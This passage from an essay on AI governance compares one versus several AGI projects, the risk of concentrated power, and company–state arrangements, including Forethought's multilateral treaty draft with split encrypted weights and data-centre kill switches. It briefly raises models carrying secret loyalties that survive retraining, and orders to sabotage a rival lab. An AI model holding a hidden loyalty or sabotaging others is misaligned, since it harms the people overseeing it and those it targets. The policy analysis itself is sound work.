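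Davidson later thought that two projects were probably better than one, and also better than six. He and Hadshar put the risk of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, which partly explains why they worry so much about concentrated power. Assuming that AI will obey sets that risk aside entirely and makes their conclusion stronger, because much of the benefit of a slower race would have been extra time to make AI obey.

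### Counting builders and counting commanders

This analysis does not make a case for companies over states. Davidson calls an arrangement centralized if a single project does the pre-training, the first and largest stage of building a model. If five companies each trained their own models but a president decided what all five systems did, that would count as five projects, even though one person commanded them all. A private firm that bought or outcompeted all its rivals would be a single project with no government in charge of it.

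A person can therefore want America to have several projects and still want the state to have the final say over them, while someone else can prefer companies to states but want only one company, if they think it is much more careful than the rest. The danger of concentrated power comes mostly from having one commander. Having several developers reduces that danger if they are independent enough to expose or resist an abuse, but contractors with the same customer may not be.

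Davidson and Hadshar propose keeping commanders roughly equal by requiring the leading project to sell other projects the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective computing power used for its best model. Unlike Cotra's sales rule, this would let buyers change a model's standing instructions, though it would not help much against a secret loyalty that survived retraining.

### Between a company and a state

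Most realistic proposals divide the work and the authority between companies and governments. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* warns that the word "nationalization" can obscure as much as it clarifies. The word also hides the differences between the four arrangements in the table, which shows how much of the company's supposed advantages each would keep.

| Arrangement | Who has the final say | Less militarism | More competence | More global concern |
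|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulated company | The company, except where the state can stop it | Mostly kept | Kept | Kept where the state allows it |
| Contractor under public command | The state | Lost | Kept for building and operating | Lost |
| Joint command with mutual vetoes | Neither side alone | Kept as a power to refuse | Kept | Kept as a power to refuse |
| Multilateral project | Member governments together | Lost, though allies can restrain each other | Kept if a company does the work | Lost, though more countries have a vote |

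A regulated company is closest to what exists now, and Bostrom's investment model is an elaborate version of it. The company chooses what its system does, and the state can forbid some of those things. The state could tighten its control gradually. *Whether governments will control AGI is important and neglected* describes a scenario in which two officials visit each leading laboratory and informally ask to follow its progress, with existing security laws to fall back on if anyone refuses. The company's advantages last until the state decides the stakes are too high, as it did with foreigners' access to Fable 5.

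Partial public ownership could make it harder to distinguish regulation from public command. Trump said in June 2026 that he and Bernie Sanders had economic views "that aren't that far apart", according to the Competitive Enterprise Institute's *The Trump-Sanders plan to nationalize AI*. Sanders has proposed a half share for the public. Whether that share would bring command would depend on whether it let the government choose the directors, and on whether the directors control the system's standing instructions.

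A contractor under public command does the technical work while the state gives the orders. Schneier on Security's *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (2026) goes a little further, proposing to turn the two companies into national laboratories under democratic control if they fail financially. Anthropic's stock market debut in November makes that look unlikely for now. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) assumes direct US government control and proposes seven safety features to reduce its risks.

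Under public command, the people who know how to build the system still build it, so the most plausible version of the premise about competence still holds. The premises about militarism and global concern no longer matter, because the state decides whom to threaten and whom to help. A contractor that objected could resign, but the state would lose little if it already had a finished superintelligence.

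Joint command keeps more of the company's character, but it would preserve the company's restraint much better than its generosity, because a veto can only block actions. A peaceable company could veto an attack or refuse to help cut off another country's medicine, and its engineers could veto an order they thought technically reckless. But the company couldn't order the system to design a vaccine for another country unless the public body agreed.

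A multilateral project would involve several states instead of one. Forethought has drafted a treaty for such a project with nine founding members: the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. The project would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and members would agree not to train comparable models outside it. Countries that stayed out but followed the rules would get a share of the profits and access to some models.

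Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AI Governance* describes how a private company, COMSAT, managed the satellite consortium for its first 15 years while member states held the votes. This precedent shows that a company can run an important international system without controlling it. It is weaker evidence about superintelligence, because a satellite network could not have helped COMSAT, or the United States, overpower the other members.

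Forethought's draft is more realistic about American power than most such plans. The United States would have 52% of the votes, enough to win any ordinary decision alone. Major decisions would need two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of two-thirds of the nine founders, so any four founders could block one. The project would encrypt the model weights and divide them among the founders, and each founder's leaders would have access to kill switches for the data centres. Forethought tentatively prefers this to a purely American project or regulated private firms, partly because a monopoly could pause without falling behind a competitor. But this would still be a single project, and one of Forethought's main doubts is that it would concentrate power.

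The draft treats releasing a model and setting limits on its constitution as major decisions, but doesn't clearly include the orders people give a model afterwards. An order to sabotage a rival laboratory might then count as an ordinary decision, which the United States could approve alone. The allies would have to prevent this through the system's standing instructions, which the draft says should keep it from being loyal to any one country or person. They would need to agree on those instructions, and be able to check them, before the system was powerful enough to make their votes irrelevant.
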